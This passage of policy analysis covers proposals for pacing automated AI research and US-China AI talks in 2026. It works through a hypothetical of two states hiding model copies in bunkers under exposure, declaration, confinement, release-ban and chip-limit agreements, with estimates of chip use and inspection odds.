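IFP published 23 recommendations in 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare ways to "pace" automated AI research. IFP treats guarding weights as their owners' job. It proposes that American agencies agree on security guidelines against theft and test them in a government facility.

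IFP's version of pacing would restrict the use of models for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research and encourage other uses. The government would set thresholds for this research and encourage developers that crossed one to shift chips and staff to safety research, new applications or serving customers. This suits existing models because their owners could keep selling access to them. But an ordinary cap on chips cannot separate research from customer service, so an international version would need inspectors who could tell what the chips were doing. IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data centre to develop such methods, and using the American dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

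That dialogue has not yet covered weights. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to it in late September 2026, and the White House said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also plan a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the talks might produce such a warning system but not comprehensive rules. One of them, Paul Triolo, pointed out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. The system could later cover stolen weights, since both governments would need to know if criminals had a dangerous model.

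A release ban is the design closest to the agenda of the US-China AI talks so far. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that the talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. Shared tests would help with a release ban because the parties need an agreed way to decide which models are too dangerous to publish.

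Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Without a text, neither side has defined what would count as breaking it. The agreement would also be very hard to verify, which suggests that the two leaders do not require verification for every promise. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, so a treaty with international inspectors seems a long way off. None of these reports mentions limits on copying weights or on fortifying AI sites.

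### Two states that sign with strong models in hand

Suppose states A and B sign an exposure agreement covering every AI site above 50 megawatts. A's best model is six months ahead of B's, and each state keeps a backup of its own model in a vault. A owns a million modern AI chips and B owns 300,000. A year later, A decides to run 30,000 agents with novel-length inputs where B cannot attack them. By the earlier estimates, this takes about 7,300 chips and 14.5 megawatts.

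If the agreement limits only sites, A can bury a 14.5-megawatt building without breaking it. B may notice the construction but would have no violation to report. B could build its own bunker, though this would take 2.4 per cent of its chips, compared with 0.7 per cent of A's. Lowering the size limit to 10 megawatts would not help much, because A could divide the chips between two buildings.

Under a declaration rule, A has to add the bunker to its list once the weights arrive. If it does, B knows where the copy is but still can't destroy it. If it doesn't, A is in breach, but B will probably find out only if someone who built or runs the bunker talks. B could then show other governments that A's declaration was false, which is more than it could do under an agreement limited to sites.

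Confinement does not prevent this plan, because both models existed before the agreement. But A's next model has to stay at monitored sites that B can attack, so A has good reason to keep improving the exempt model in its bunker, where no inspector is watching.

A release ban does not affect A's agents either. It may even widen the gap between A and everyone else, because companies in B and other countries could no longer build on strong published models.

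Only a chip limit would make the bunker itself a violation that inspectors had a fair chance of detecting. Suppose each state may run 1,000 chips outside monitored sites. A would exceed the limit by about 6,300 chips, and if B's inspectors had a complete register of A's chips, about 480 random checks would give them a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But if A shortened its agents' inputs to medium length, 30,000 agents would need only about 650 chips, and the bunker would be legal.

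B would want a lower cap, while A would prefer no cap. With a cap of 200 chips, both could still use their hidden models for planning, but A's fleet of agents would be more than three times the size the cap allows, even with medium-length inputs. B's inspectors would need about 6,700 checks to have the same chance of catching A with 450 extra chips.
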